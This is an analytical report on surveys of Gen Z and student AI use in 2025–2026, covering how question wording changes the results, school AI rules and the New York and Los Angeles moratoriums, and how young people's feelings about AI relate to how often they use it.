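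Workers have access to a tool if they can use it, whether or not they ever do. An employer can raise access to 100% in a day by buying licences for its whole staff. The 50% is also a relative increase, so it could mean a rise from 20% of workers to 30%, or from 40% to 60%. In relative terms, the share of Gen Z using AI at least weekly rose by about 9%, from 47% to 51%.

Whether the share of hours grew more than Gen Z's use depends on the unit. The share of hours rose by 39% in relative terms, far more than Gen Z's 9%, but by 1.6 percentage points, less than Gen Z's 4.

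If 40% of workers use AI and everyone works a 40-hour week, a rise in the share of all work hours spent using AI from 4.1% to 5.7% means that each user's time with it rises from 4.1 to 5.7 hours a week. For the same increase with each user's time staying at 4.1 hours, the share of workers using AI would have had to rise from 40% to about 56%.

The population also differs. School students and many college students work few or no hours, so someone who uses AI only for homework hardly affects the total. Full-time staff also count for more in the figure than people who work a few shifts a week, as many young people do.

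A fairer comparison would use the share of young workers who use AI in their jobs. NORC found that 42% of adults under 30 used AI at their workplace at least occasionally in April 2025, and 58% did by November. Most of that increase came after August, when their personal use was barely growing. Answers to Gallup's question about "daily life" may not reflect all of this increase.

NORC's figures suggest that young people's use of AI at work was growing in 2025, which fits Gallup's contrast between work and daily life. But the tracker's results for spring 2026 don't fit Gallup's suggestion that growth depends on the workplace. PPC Land reports that weekly personal use among all adults rose from 47% to 63% between February and May, while business use rose from 26% to 33%. In the Elon survey, 49% of adults without a job used AI weekly.

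### What usage records capture

Web traffic and company logs record what people do, so they don't depend on people's memory or their idea of what counts as AI. They can also show longer sessions, extra messages and changes from week to week.

Counting users can give a very different picture from counting activity. In the May tracker, ChatGPT reached 43% of US adults and Gemini 38%. But in January 2026 figures from the web analytics company Similarweb, cited by PPC Land, ChatGPT had around 65% of global traffic to AI websites and Gemini had 22%. The dates and countries differ, and Gemini was growing quickly, but much of the gap probably reflects how often each person visits, since someone who opens Gemini once in a week counts as a user just as much as someone who uses ChatGPT every day.

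Data from the analytics company Datos cover nearly the same year as Gallup's two surveys. AI tools' share of US desktop search events rose by about a quarter, from 1.31% in the first quarter of 2025 to 1.65% a year later, while Gallup found that weekly or more frequent use among Gen Z rose by about 9%. The Datos figure covers all ages and leaves out phones, so it can't show that young people used AI more intensively, but it does show how activity can grow faster than the number of regular users.

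The main difficulty with these records is determining users' ages. The OECD's *How people are using GenAI chatbots* uses Similarweb's data to compare chatbot use across countries and demographic groups, but a website visit doesn't reveal the visitor's age, so measurement companies have to ask for it or infer it. Chatbot companies know more about people with accounts, but users can enter a false age, share a login or use several products. No company's logs include people who never use its product, so calculating a figure such as Gallup's 51% from them also requires a separate estimate of how many young people there are.

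Usage logs are better suited than surveys to finding seasonal changes. If students use AI mostly for schoolwork, activity should fall in the summer and recover when classes resume. Gallup largely avoided this seasonal effect by interviewing in late winter both times. Comparing spring with August is less reliable, because a drop in students' use could hide growth among everyone else. In NORC's surveys, young adults' personal use rose between April and August, so a summer drop can't explain that increase.

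### Which differences come from the wording

The latest figures for young people range from 51% to 78%, and much of that spread comes from what each pollster counted.

| Source | Date | Ages | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | February–March 2026 | 14–29 | Using AI daily or weekly in daily life | 51% |
| Gottfried and colleagues | February 2026 | 18–29 | Ever using AI chatbots | 66% |
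| NORC | November 2025 | 18–29 | Using AI for personal activities at least occasionally | 73% |
| PPC Land | May 2026 | 18–34 | Using an AI platform in the past week | 78% |

The tracker's 78% and Gallup's 51% both describe weekly use, but Gallup asked about habits, while SSRS asked about the past week. A person who uses AI once a month would answer "monthly" to Gallup, but has about a one-in-four chance of having used it in the past week. With 11% of Gen Z using AI monthly and 20% once every few months, asking about the past week would have added about 4 points to Gallup's weekly figure. The remaining gap of more than 20 points must come from other differences, including the dates, the ages and the list of products.

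Naming products probably helps people remember using them, but it may also lead them to count AI they came across by accident. In February 2026, 25% of adults told SSRS they had used Gemini in the past week, while 24% told Pew they had ever used it. The weekly figure should be much lower than the other if both groups understood the question the same way. PPC Land notes that someone who reaches Gemini once through a Google search may report weekly use. In Pew's survey, 72% of adults under 30 read AI summaries in search results, more than the 66% who use chatbots, so counting such encounters could change the results substantially.

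Even the results for daily use disagree. Pew found that 31% of adults under 30 use chatbots daily, while Gallup found that 22% of Gen Z use AI daily, although AI is the broader term. Gallup's inclusion of younger people can't explain the whole gap, because those aged 14 to 17 make up about a quarter of Gen Z. Even if none of them used AI daily, the figure for those aged 18 to 29 would be only 29%. Pew's answers included "about once a day", which people who skip the odd day may choose, and its question did not limit use to "daily life". The 9-point gap is three times as large as the rise in daily use that Gallup measured over a year, so changes over time are only meaningful within a single survey.

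Pew's data and the news figures show that by early 2026, AI use was growing more slowly among the youngest adults than among people slightly older. Gallup's small rise fits that pattern, but NORC's surveys don't. The surveys also show that use among adults as a whole was still growing quickly. The SSRS tracker, which covers AI use twice a month, could show whether young adults shared in the spring increase, but SSRS sells the full results to subscribers.

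## AI use among school students and young adults

School students use generative AI somewhat more than young adults do. In the 2026 survey, Gallup found that 56% of K-12 students used it at least weekly, compared with 48% of Gen Z adults. The 8-point gap is just above the combined margin of error of about 7.1 points. Because both percentages are rounded, the unrounded gap could be as small as 7 points, which would not be statistically significant.

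Gallup's larger 2025 survey is better evidence of a gap. In that survey, 53% of high school students used AI regularly, compared with 45% of adults, which is also an 8-point gap. Its margin of error was about 5 points if about three quarters of the K-12 students were in high school. Middle school students, at 41%, were well below high school students, but their difference from adults was within the margin of error. Regular use therefore seems to have been higher among high school students than among middle school students or adults.

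### Fewer middle school students in the 2026 sample

The student figures for the two years cover different ages, because the youngest respondents were 13 in the earlier survey and 14 in 2026. In late winter, nearly all 13-year-olds are in middle school, but only about half of 14-year-olds are. If each one-year age group is about the same size, middle school students fell from roughly 27% to 11% of the K-12 students in the survey.

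Losing them raises the student average even if nobody's habits change (a composition effect). At the 2025 rates for middle and high school, the average is about 50% with the 2025 mix of students and about 52% with the 2026 mix. The change in who was in the sample therefore accounts for about 2 of the 6 points between that 50% and the 56% Gallup found in 2026.

The remaining 4 points are within the 6.3-point margin of error for a change among students. Use among adults rose from 45% to 48%, which is also within that group's margin of 5.7 points. The surveys therefore can't show which group, if either, accounted for the small rise in overall use, or that the gap widened. With middle school students included in both years, the gap went from about 5 points to 8, but the margin for that change is more than 8 points.

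Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) also found that younger children use AI less. SSRS surveyed 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 for the nonprofit in March 2026. Of those aged 9 to 12, 44% used AI at least weekly, compared with 56% of those aged 13 to 15 and 61% of those aged 16 and 17. Measured use should therefore rise if a sample loses its youngest members.

### What happens after high school

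The adult figure combines college students with people who have left education, so the fact that it is lower doesn't mean that people use AI less after high school. *More Students Use AI for Homework* (Schwartz and Diliberti, 2026) covers surveys of middle school, high school and college students by the research organisation RAND. According to Education Week (2026), college students used AI the most of the three groups.

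If three in ten Gen Z adults were in college and 60% of them used AI weekly, the rate among other Gen Z adults would have to be about 43% for the overall adult rate to be 48%. The real divide would then be between people in education and people who have left it. Separate figures for college students would be the simplest way to check this, but Gallup's reports don't give them.

### Do other surveys find the same gap?

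Pew found similar rates of chatbot use among teenagers and young adults. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports that 64% of teenagers aged 13 to 17 use chatbots, and about three in ten use them daily. In Pew's February 2026 survey of adults, 66% of those under 30 used chatbots, and 31% used them daily. The margin of error for the difference in overall use is between 5 and 6 points, so a true lead of 8 points for teenagers would be hard to reconcile with these results.

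But Pew's 64% and 66% include people who use chatbots only now and then, so weekly use could still differ between the two groups. Pew also surveyed the teenagers in September and October 2025, more than four months before the adults. Students' use was growing at the time and could have overtaken the adults' by the winter.

In RAND surveys, the share of students using AI for homework rose from 48% in May 2025 to 62% in December, according to eSchool News' *Student use of AI for homework rises* (2026). MeriTalk's *AI Use for Homework Jumps* reports that middle and high school students drove the increase. Use rose from 30% to 46% among middle school students. Among high school students, it rose from 49% to either 60% in December, according to Education Week, or 63%, according to K-12 Dive.

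The December survey had 1,214 respondents. If a third of them were in high school, the May survey was the same size, and the weights were as uneven as Gallup's, a change among high school students would need to exceed about 10 points to be distinguishable from sampling error. Both published figures imply a larger change, though the 60% figure only narrowly.

RAND found a larger increase than Gallup did, but the two results don't necessarily conflict. RAND counted students who used AI for homework at all, so it would include someone who tries it on one essay a month, who would not count as a weekly user in Gallup's survey. Gallup's estimate for students is also imprecise enough that the real growth could have been 10 points.

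Other surveys also suggest that AI use for schoolwork is growing, although their questions differ too much to measure the growth. Pew found that 13% of teenagers had used ChatGPT for schoolwork in 2023 and 26% in 2024, according to The Star's *More than half of teens use chatbots for schoolwork, survey finds* (2026). The 54% figure for autumn 2025 covers any chatbot, so the wider question accounts for part of the increase since 2024. Common Sense Media's *Teens Who Use AI for Schoolwork Are Handing Off Critical Thinking* (2026) puts the share using any AI for schoolwork at 70%.

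Schoolwork may account for much of the gap in Gallup's survey between K-12 students, 56% of whom used AI at least weekly, and Gen Z adults, 48% of whom did. The Common Sense census from March implies a similar figure for those aged 13 to 17, about 58%, although it also counted AI summaries in search results. The same nonprofit's later survey asked about chatbots and AI companions in free time, and Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) reports that 47% of teenagers used them at least weekly, close to Gallup's figure for Gen Z adults. In August 2025, NORC found that 46% of adults under 30 used AI at least weekly for personal activities.

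These surveys are too different to prove it, but they suggest that teenagers and young adults may use AI about equally often outside school and work. If so, part of the 8-point gap could come from how each group understood Gallup's question about "daily life". Teenagers could easily count homework, which takes up many of their evenings, while adults may leave out what they do at work.

Most of these surveys also share a weakness, which is that they reached teenagers through parents on a standing panel. Gallup and Pew's polling partner did this, and SSRS's *The Common Sense Media Census* (2026) explains that SSRS did too. If teenagers underreport their AI use because a parent is nearby, all three surveys could have the same error, and comparing their results wouldn't expose it.

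### School rules and access

Schools changed their approach to AI much faster than students changed how often they used it. These are the shares of K-12 students who answered yes to Gallup:

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| School has rules on using AI for schoolwork | 51% | 74% |
| Can access AI tools on a school computer | 36% | 49% |
| May use AI for schoolwork (if the school has rules) | 55% | 65% |
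| School provides AI tools for schoolwork | Not asked | 28% |

The rises in the first three rows are all larger than their margins of error. The loss of middle school students from the sample explains little of the 23-point increase in reported rules. In 2025, 45% of middle school students and 54% of high school students reported rules, and at those rates the change in the sample adds only 1 to 2 points.

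The third row leaves out students whose schools have no rules. Multiplying it by the first row gives the share of all K-12 students with explicit permission to use AI, which rose from 28% to about 48%. Gallup includes students who say permission depends on the teacher or the assignment. An additional fifth of students could therefore use AI openly for at least some of their schoolwork, but at least weekly use rose by only about 4 points after adjusting for the change in ages. Unless something else was holding use down, permission can't have had a large effect on how many students used AI weekly.

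Only 28% of students get AI tools from their school, far fewer than are allowed to use them. In an interview with Walsh (2026) in *Frustration, Skepticism*, Gallup researcher Zach Hrynowski suggests one reason is that schools that can't afford licences may let students use a free chatbot or a family subscription instead. A new policy at those schools changes what students are allowed to do but doesn't give them new tools.

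RAND found far fewer rules than Gallup did, with only about one in three middle and high school students reporting a schoolwide rule on using AI for homework, and fewer than one in ten saying their school permitted it, according to K-12 Dive. The word "schoolwide" probably explains much of the difference. A student whose English teacher allows AI and whose history teacher bans it could tell Gallup that the school has rules and tell RAND that it has no schoolwide rule. The Common Sense Media census asked whether a school or teacher had explained what students should and shouldn't use AI for, and 73% said yes, close to Gallup's figure. Much of the increase in Gallup's survey may therefore come from individual teachers setting rules for their own classes.

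Gallup's 2025 report found that students at schools with clear policies were more likely to use AI regularly. A clear rule allowing AI could plausibly increase use, because 47% of students had at some point wanted to use it for schoolwork but weren't sure whether they could.

But these schools also differ in other ways. In 2025, 66% of students in the wealthiest counties reported AI rules at their school, compared with 34% in the poorest. Family income, home computers and the subjects a school offers could affect how much students use AI, whether or not their school has a policy. The link with income is also inconsistent. Students from lower-income households were the least likely to report rules in 2026, but more likely than others to have permission and to get AI tools from their school. In Pew's survey, 20% of teenagers in households earning under $30,000 did all or most of their schoolwork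 with a chatbot's help, compared with 7% in those earning $75,000 or more.

Student use can also lead schools to adopt rules. Hrynowski told Walsh that schools need a policy because students are already using AI. If schools adopt policies for that reason, policies and use would be associated even if the policies had no effect on students. In 2026, 41% of K-12 students thought that all or most of their classmates used AI when they weren't supposed to, up from 32% a year earlier. Students may overestimate this, but if they are even partly right, permission partly legitimizes what students were already doing, and a student who already used AI every week would still be counted as a weekly user.

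### Parents who use AI

Students whose parents often use AI are the most likely to use it often themselves. According to the trade outlet Isarta's summary of the Gallup report, 80% of students whose parents use AI daily use it at least weekly, compared with 26% of those whose parents never use it. Gallup's text describes the same pattern but leaves the numbers to a chart, so the exact size of the gap given here comes from Isarta's account.

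A 54-point difference would be far too large to come from sampling chance. If each of those groups made up a fifth of the students, the margin of error for the difference would be about 14 points. The 54-point difference would also be much larger than the gap between students and adults, or any difference Gallup reports by race or gender.

Even if children whose parents use AI were more likely to use it themselves, that wouldn't show that the parents caused it. A paid chatbot subscription makes AI easier to use for everyone in the household, and parents and children tend to share an income, a neighbourhood and often opinions about technology. A teenager could also influence a parent, for example by showing them how to use ChatGPT. A longitudinal study could test whether parents influence their children by following families in which a parent starts using AI and checking whether the child's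 use then rises more than in similar families where no parent starts.

Parents often don't know what their children do with AI. In the Pew survey, McClain and colleagues found that 51% of parents thought their teenager used chatbots and 28% weren't sure, while 64% of teenagers reported using them. This makes close supervision a less likely explanation, though it doesn't rule out parents influencing their children by example.

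In Gallup's 2026 survey, 59% of K-12 students had talked to their parents about AI. Of those, 79% had discussed the risk of relying on it too much, and 62% had discussed practical uses such as learning or finishing tasks more efficiently.

Even if parents strongly affect how much their children use AI, that would explain why some students use it more than others, but not why students use it more than young adults. Explaining that difference would require data on how often the young adults' parents use AI, or evidence that parental influence weakens after children leave home, and Gallup reports neither.

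### Employers and use at work

In 2025, Gallup found that 30% of Gen Z adults used AI for their work at least monthly. The rate was higher among workers with a bachelor's degree (45%) than among those with a high school diploma (27%).

The differences by policy were larger. These are the shares of Gen Z workers who used AI for their jobs at least weekly, leaving out those whose employers prohibit it:

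- 55% where the employer's policy was extremely clear
- 26% to 44% where it was less clear
- 13% where the employer had no policy

A single survey can't measure the impact of employers' AI policies, although Gallup titles the chart "Impact of Employers' Policies". A software company is more likely than a restaurant to write an AI policy, and its staff have more tasks that AI can do. An employer may also write the policy because staff have already started using AI. The pattern remained when Gallup excluded the roughly 29% of Gen Z workers who said AI didn't exist for their work. This removes the most obvious difference between workplaces, but not differences in occupation, education or how useful AI is for a particular job.

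In the same survey, 55% of workers said their employer had no AI rules, and only about one in ten described the rules as extremely clear. Most young workers were therefore in workplaces with low use, whatever the cause. The 2026 report has no comparable figure for use at work, so it can't show whether policies or use changed over the year. In NORC's August 2025 poll, 53% of adults under 30 said they never used AI at work, well above the share who never used it for personal activities.

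### Why wider access might not raise the headline figure

Hrynowski told Walsh that schools and workplaces were using AI more while Gen Z was not. Both can be true if lack of access isn't what keeps young people from using AI. Anyone with a phone can use a free chatbot, so schools and employers often give access to people who already have it. That may change where they use AI, or let them use it more openly, without changing their answer to Gallup's question.

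Access could also have an effect too small for the survey to detect. Suppose a quarter of the 20% of students who gained explicit permission started using AI weekly because of it. At least weekly use among students would then rise by 5 points. But K-12 students make up only about 28% of Gen Z, so the overall figure would rise by 1.4 points. Gallup's two surveys would probably not detect either change.

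Similarly, if workers don't count their jobs as "daily life", an employer could give all its staff AI tools, and they could all use them heavily, without changing the headline figure.

Therefore, neither the flat use nor the higher use under clear policies shows whether wider access worked. To test its effect, researchers would need to compare young people whose access changed with otherwise similar young people whose access didn't, ideally measuring both groups before and after the change.

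### The restrictions in New York and Los Angeles

Two large school districts made a change of that kind in September 2026, six months after Gallup's interviews ended. On September 2, New York City announced a one-year moratorium on student use of generative AI through 8th grade. The moratorium affects nearly 600,000 students, two thirds of the system's enrolment, according to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026). It makes exceptions for students with disabilities, multilingual learners and career programmes such as computer science, and teachers may still use AI to plan lessons.

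New York City has not banned AI tools outright in high schools, but will allow them only in pilots, for up to 50,000 students and at most five classes per school. Students can spend up to 15 minutes a week with Quill, a reading and writing tool, and up to 20 minutes with Edia, which coaches them through maths problems. All high school students will also have two 45-minute lessons a year on how AI works and its risks.

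Los Angeles went further, restricting all students' access to AI for the 2026–27 school year while the district reviews how classes use it, according to K-12 Dive (2026). Previously, students aged 13 and over could use approved tools after completing a digital citizenship course. Tech Policy Press' *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* estimates that the change affects 378,000 students. More restrictions may follow, since candidates for Chicago's school board are signing a pledge to seek a three-year moratorium, according to Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom* (2026).

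Neither policy prevents students from using AI elsewhere. LAist reports that the Los Angeles block applies to district-issued devices, so students can still use AI on their own phones and computers. Even on school equipment, a complete ban is difficult because ordinary software increasingly includes generative AI. Victor Lee, a Stanford education professor interviewed in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (Klein, 2026), expects disputes over tools that policy writers did not have in mind. For example, Google's search results now include AI summaries by default, and Los Angeles has told students not to interact with them.

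The restrictions will probably have almost no effect on Gallup's national figures. Gen Z's youngest members turn 14 in 2026, so nearly all of the generation has left the grades covered by New York's moratorium. If Los Angeles's enrolment is spread evenly across grades, the city has roughly 115,000 of the country's approximately 17 million high school students. If 56% of those 115,000 students used AI weekly and all of them stopped, weekly use among high school students nationally would fall by about 0.4 percentage points. A sample like Gallup's 656 K-12 students would include around five from Los Angeles.

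A survey within the districts could better test whether school access matters. If weekly use fell among Los Angeles high school students but not in similar districts nearby, that would be stronger evidence than any of the associations in Gallup's reports. If use in Los Angeles stayed the same, students were probably using AI mostly on their own devices. New York plans to report on its moratorium and pilots, with recommendations for later school years, but the city didn't say in its announcement whether it will measure what students do at home.

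## How feelings differ between daily users, less frequent users and non-users

How often young people use AI is closely related to how they feel about it. In the 2026 survey, 44% of daily users agreed that AI makes them excited, compared with 4% of people who never use it. Non-users were more than three times as likely as daily users to feel angry about AI.

| "Artificial intelligence makes me ..." | All Gen Z | Daily users | Less frequent users (estimate) | Non-users |
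|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curious | 49% | 69% | 48% | 28% |
| Anxious | 42% | 28% | 41% | 60% |
| Angry | 31% | 18% | 26% | 59% |
| Excited | 22% | 44% | 19% | 4% |
| Hopeful | 18% | 38% | 15% | 2% |

Curiosity is the most common of the five feelings. Gallup's Zach Hrynowski was describing only the other four, which Gallup had also asked about in 2025, when he told Walsh that anger and anxiety are now the most prevalent emotions.

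### How to estimate the middle group

Gallup's text gives exact figures only for daily users and non-users. Less frequent users (people who use AI weekly, monthly or every few months) make up the other 60% of Gen Z, and we can estimate their feelings from the overall result:

(all Gen Z − 0.22 × daily users − 0.19 × non-users) / 0.60

For anger, daily users contribute 0.22 × 18, or 4.0 points, to the overall 31%, and non-users contribute 0.19 × 59, or 11.2 points. That leaves 15.8 points for less frequent users, and dividing by their share, 0.60, gives 26%. Rounding in the published percentages could put each estimate off by up to about 1.5 points, in addition to sampling error.

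The estimates suggest that daily users stand out mainly for their excitement and non-users for their anger. Excitement is 25 points lower among less frequent users than among daily users, and another 15 points lower among non-users. Anger is only 8 points higher among less frequent users than among daily users, but another 33 points higher among non-users.

Nearly half of less frequent users use AI every week, and a third use it only every few months. Axios reports that daily users are more curious, excited and hopeful than weekly users. If anger also rises steadily as use falls, at least 18% of weekly users must be angry, since 18% of daily users are. At most 34% of people who use AI monthly or every few months could then be angry, far below the 59% of non-users.

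In Gallup's 2025 survey, 62% of daily users were excited about AI, 18 points more than in 2026. So were 30% of people who used it no more than monthly and about 10% of those who had never used it. If the 30% excludes people who had never used AI, about 45% of weekly users must have been excited for the overall figure to be 36%. Excitement would then have fallen by 15 to 20 points with each step from daily to weekly to occasional use and then to none.

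### Which differences are large enough to trust

About 350 of the 1,572 respondents in 2026 used AI daily, and about 300 never used it. If the weights are as uneven in these groups as in the whole sample, the groups are equivalent to simple random samples of about 160 and 140 people. Each group's margin of error is then about 8 points, and the margin for a difference between them is about 11 points. The smallest of the five differences is 32 points, for anxiety, so chance can't explain any of them.

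Percentages close to zero have narrower margins of error, but they depend on very few people. Before weighting, the 4% of 300 non-users who feel excited are 12 people, and the 2% who feel hopeful are six. The plausible range is roughly 2% to 9% for excitement and 1% to 6% for hope. Both feelings are clearly rare among non-users, but the survey can't show whether excitement or hope is rarer.

Comparisons with less frequent users are less certain. The 8-point difference in anger between them and daily users is about as large as its margin of error, which is 7 to 9 points depending on the method. The differences in curiosity, excitement and hope are all more than 20 points, well outside their margins.

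Daily users were more often hopeful (38%) than anxious (28%), but this 10-point difference may also be due to sampling error. The same people were asked about both feelings, so the margin of error for the difference depends on how many felt both. If the two feelings were unrelated, the margin would be about 10 points, as large as the difference.

### Most angry young people use AI

Although non-users are the angriest group, most angry people in Gen Z use AI. Non-users account for about 36% of them, less frequent users for 51% and daily users for 13%. The share who use AI at least every few months is higher among anxious people, at 73%.

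These numbers support Hrynowski's comment to The 74 that Gen Z isn't simply divided into people who adopt AI and love it and people who avoid it and dislike it. Excitement fits that division more closely, since non-users make up only about 3% of those who feel excited. But daily users make up less than half, because the group of less frequent users is much larger.

Gallup calls frequency of use the "strongest predictor of positive sentiment toward AI". Daily users and non-users do differ greatly in excitement, by 40 points, but anxiety also varies greatly with age. In 2025, Gallup found that 53% of Gen Z adults were anxious about AI, compared with 21% of those still at school. That 32-point difference was at least as large as the one between people who had never used AI (55%) and daily users (29%).

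Age could also explain part of the relationship between use and anxiety, if non-users are more likely to be adults. If adults had made up 75% of non-users and 60% of daily users in 2025, the difference in age would have accounted for about 5 of the 26 points between the two groups, at the rates above. A comparison of groups at one moment can't show whether using AI changes how people feel.

### Many people have mixed feelings

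Since each emotion is a separate question, the groups overlap. The 2025 report sorted respondents by which combination of the four emotions they felt:

- 26% felt only excitement or hope
- 30% felt only anxiety or anger
- 17% felt at least one of each kind
- 27% felt none of the four

Altogether, 43% of respondents had a positive feeling about AI and 47% had a negative one. If the two were unrelated, about 20% would have reported both, slightly more than the 17% who did. Of the people with a positive feeling, 40% also had a negative one, compared with 53% of everyone else. So whether someone was excited or hopeful about AI was a poor guide to whether they were also anxious or angry.

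Feelings of the same kind, positive or negative, overlapped more than feelings of different kinds. In 2025, 36% were excited and 27% were hopeful, but only 43% felt at least one of these, so 20% felt both. The same calculation shows that 16% were both anxious and angry. About three quarters of angry people were also anxious, but most anxious people were not angry.

The group with none of the four feelings was almost as large as the one with only negative feelings. It includes people who chose the neutral answer to every question. They may be indifferent to AI or undecided about it.

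Gallup's 2026 report doesn't show which emotions people felt together, but its figures set some limits for non-users. Of the non-users, 60% were anxious and 59% were angry, so at least 19% were both. At most 6% were excited or hopeful, even if no one was both. Since 28% were curious, at least 22% were curious about AI without being excited or hopeful about it. Gallup groups curiosity with the positive emotions, but people can also be curious about something that worries them.

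### Who the non-users are and why they abstain

In Gallup's survey, 19% of Gen Z never used AI in daily life. Non-use is much more common when the question is only about chatbots. *Why don't people use chatbots?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 34% of adults under 30 never use one, compared with 77% of those aged 65 and over. Some of the young adults who never use chatbots would count as AI users in Gallup's survey, for example because they use AI to edit images.

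Pew asked all adult non-users whether each of five possible reasons was a major or minor reason for not using chatbots:

| Reason | Major reason | Major or minor reason |
|---|---|---|
| Not interested | 60% | 83% |
| Concerned about use of personal information | 54% | 79% |
| Don't trust chatbots to be accurate | 45% | 76% |
| Don't know how to use them | 29% | 55% |
| Think others will judge them | 3% | 14% |

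Two thirds of non-users thought they were unlikely to use a chatbot in the next 12 months, including 40% who said they were not at all likely to. Only 5% thought it very or extremely likely.

These answers come mainly from older people. If under-30s are a fifth of adults, they make up only about one in eight non-users, and most of the rest are over 50. Not knowing how to use a chatbot is probably a less common reason among young non-users. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 66% of adults under 30 had heard a lot about chatbots, compared with 20% of those aged 65 and over. About 30% of the younger group were very or extremely confident using them, compared with 6% of the older group.

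Pew's list also leaves out the objections that would best explain anger, such as AI's effects on jobs, artists or the environment. Someone who avoids AI for one of these reasons would have to choose "not interested" or reject all five listed reasons, so Pew's results can't show how much non-use is a protest.

Young people do raise such objections in interviews and comments. The newsletter The Up and Up asked its Gen Z readers what older people misunderstand about their experience with AI, and published responses in *ai anxiety core*. A 19-year-old in Pennsylvania says they hate AI because it is "taking our data, water, and resources". Another respondent uses it to write practice problems for physics and calculus but tries to limit this because AI consumes water. An 18-year-old in Ohio is angry with themselves for using it too much. Only the first of the three clearly rejects AI, so the same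 objections can lead one person to abstain and another to use it with regret.

People who refuse to use AI may also tend to have friends who refuse. Tangermann (2026), in *Gen Z Is Turning Against AI in an Incredible Way*, quotes Sharon Freystaetter, who left a technology job over ethical concerns. She told The Verge that everyone in her immediate peer group avoids AI except friends in computer science, who more or less have to use it. Hers is only one account, and only a national survey could show how common such groups are.

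Some young people have more practical reasons for not using AI. AsiaOne's *Young adults under 35 report lowest AI adoption* (2026) describes a 27-year-old executive assistant in Singapore who chooses not to use AI for emails and routine tasks, partly because checking and refining what it writes takes time. That fits the concern about accuracy in Pew's survey.

Fear of judgement may matter more at work than Pew's 14% suggests. *Only 18% of Gen Z workers want to build AI skills* (Lin, 2026) reports on a survey of more than 1,800 US white-collar workers by the advisory firm Seramount, in which 58% of workers aged 29 and under used AI in their jobs, compared with 67% of Generation X, the highest share of any generation. Lin suggests that young workers fear a stigma, and cites research indicating that they have reason to. But Pew asked only people who never use chatbots, and many people who avoid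 AI at work use it at home.

### Worries among young adults who use AI

According to *Gen Z believes using AI is making their colleagues dumb and lazy* (Rogelberg, 2026), an earlier Gallup survey of nearly 2,500 US adults aged 18 to 28 in October 2025 found that 79% believed AI makes people lazier and 62% were concerned that it makes people less smart. *How Gen Z Uses Gen AI* (Lira, Folk and colleagues, 2026) presented the results in Harvard Business Review.

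Many of those people used AI themselves. EMARKETER's *Study shows Gen Z relies on AI for work* reports that 74% had used a chatbot in the past month. Since 79% thought AI makes people lazier, at least 53% of respondents, or 72% of recent users, must have both held that view and used a chatbot. By the same calculation, at least 36% of respondents, or about half of recent users, had used one while worrying that AI makes people less smart.

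As in the later Gen Z survey, people who used AI more often worried less. But in October 2025 even most users shared the worries, whereas only 28% of daily users in 2026 said AI makes them anxious. Differences between the questions probably explain much of that contrast. The 2026 question was about an emotion the respondent feels, while the 2025 questions were about what happens to people in general. Benjamin Lira Luttges, who led the 2025 research, suggested to Rogelberg that respondents may think AI makes other people lazy but not themselves.

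Gallup's 2025 Gen Z survey included more direct questions about respondents' own lives. Daily users were the most positive group overall, but 43% of them thought AI would hurt their ability to think carefully about information, while 33% thought it would help.

EMARKETER also reports that 65% of the young adults in the October survey thought AI weakens critical thinking, while only 15% named false or misleading answers as their top concern. Accuracy was a much more common concern among the non-users in Pew's survey, though the two questions aren't equivalent, since people can have several reasons for avoiding chatbots but only one top concern. Still, it would make sense if people who distrust AI's answers avoid it, and those who rely on it worry more about becoming dependent.

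About one in six young adults in the same survey used AI even when told they shouldn't, according to The Up and Up's *Good luck banning AI*. The newsletter compares the 74% who had used a chatbot in the past month with a Pew figure of 58% from the previous year. EMARKETER presents the two numbers as growth, but Pew's figure is the share who had ever used ChatGPT.

### Why the pattern reverses between age groups

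Within Gen Z, the people who use AI most feel best about it, but Pew found almost the opposite pattern across age groups. Adults under 30 were the most likely to use chatbots, but 48% of them expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years and 14% expected a positive one. Only 23% of people aged 65 and over used chatbots, and 35% of that age group expected a negative effect and 15% a positive one.

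If young people are more pessimistic about AI than older people at every level of use, the youngest group can contain the most users and still be the most negative, even though its users are happier with AI than its non-users. Pew's published tables don't break down each age group by chatbot use, so they can't confirm this explanation.

Older people were also more often unsure. When asked how AI would affect them, 37% of adults under 30 and 28% of those aged 65 and over expected a negative effect, but 29% of the older group answered "not sure", compared with 12% of the younger. Among people who gave an opinion, the oldest group was nearly as likely to be negative as the youngest (41% and 43%), while the age groups in between were less so (35% to 37%).

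Race and gender fit Gallup's pattern better than age does. Asian adults were the most likely to use chatbots (70%) and were the only racial or ethnic group in which more people expected AI to affect them positively (41%) than negatively (20%). Women were less likely than men to use chatbots daily and more likely to expect harm.

Pew also compared people by how much they had heard about AI. Of those who had heard a lot, 29% expected it to affect them positively, compared with 17% of those who had heard a little, but 31% of each group expected a negative effect. In Gallup's survey, by contrast, frequent users were not only more optimistic but also less anxious and angry. People can hear a lot about AI's dangers without using it.

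The reversal between age groups did not appear in AsiaOne's survey in Singapore, where adults under 35 reported the lowest use of AI and were also more likely to see its impact as negative.

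## How feelings changed over the year and whether use improves them

Gen Z was much less excited and hopeful about AI in early 2026 than a year before, and much angrier. Anxiety barely changed. These are the shares who agreed with the four statements that Gallup used in both surveys:

| "Artificial intelligence makes me ..." | 2025 | 2026 | Change in points | Approximate margin for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
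| Excited | 36% | 22% | −14 | ±3.8 |
| Hopeful | 27% | 18% | −9 | ±3.5 |
| Angry | 22% | 31% | +9 | ±3.9 |
| Anxious | 41% | 42% | +1 | ±4.3 |

The margins of error use the effective sample sizes estimated earlier, about 1,670 interviews in 2025 and 740 in 2026. The changes in excitement, hope and anger are each more than twice their margins, so sampling chance is very unlikely to explain them.

Students leaving school can't account for the fall in excitement either. About a sixteenth of Gen Z left school between the two surveys. Even if all of them had been excited as students and lost that excitement as adults, the overall figure would have fallen by only about 6 points.

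Leaving school matters more for anxiety, which was more common among adults (53%) than among K-12 students (21%) in 2025. If school leavers became anxious at the adult rate, they added about 2 points to the overall figure. Gallup measured a rise of only 1 point, so anxiety may not have risen among people at the same stage of life.

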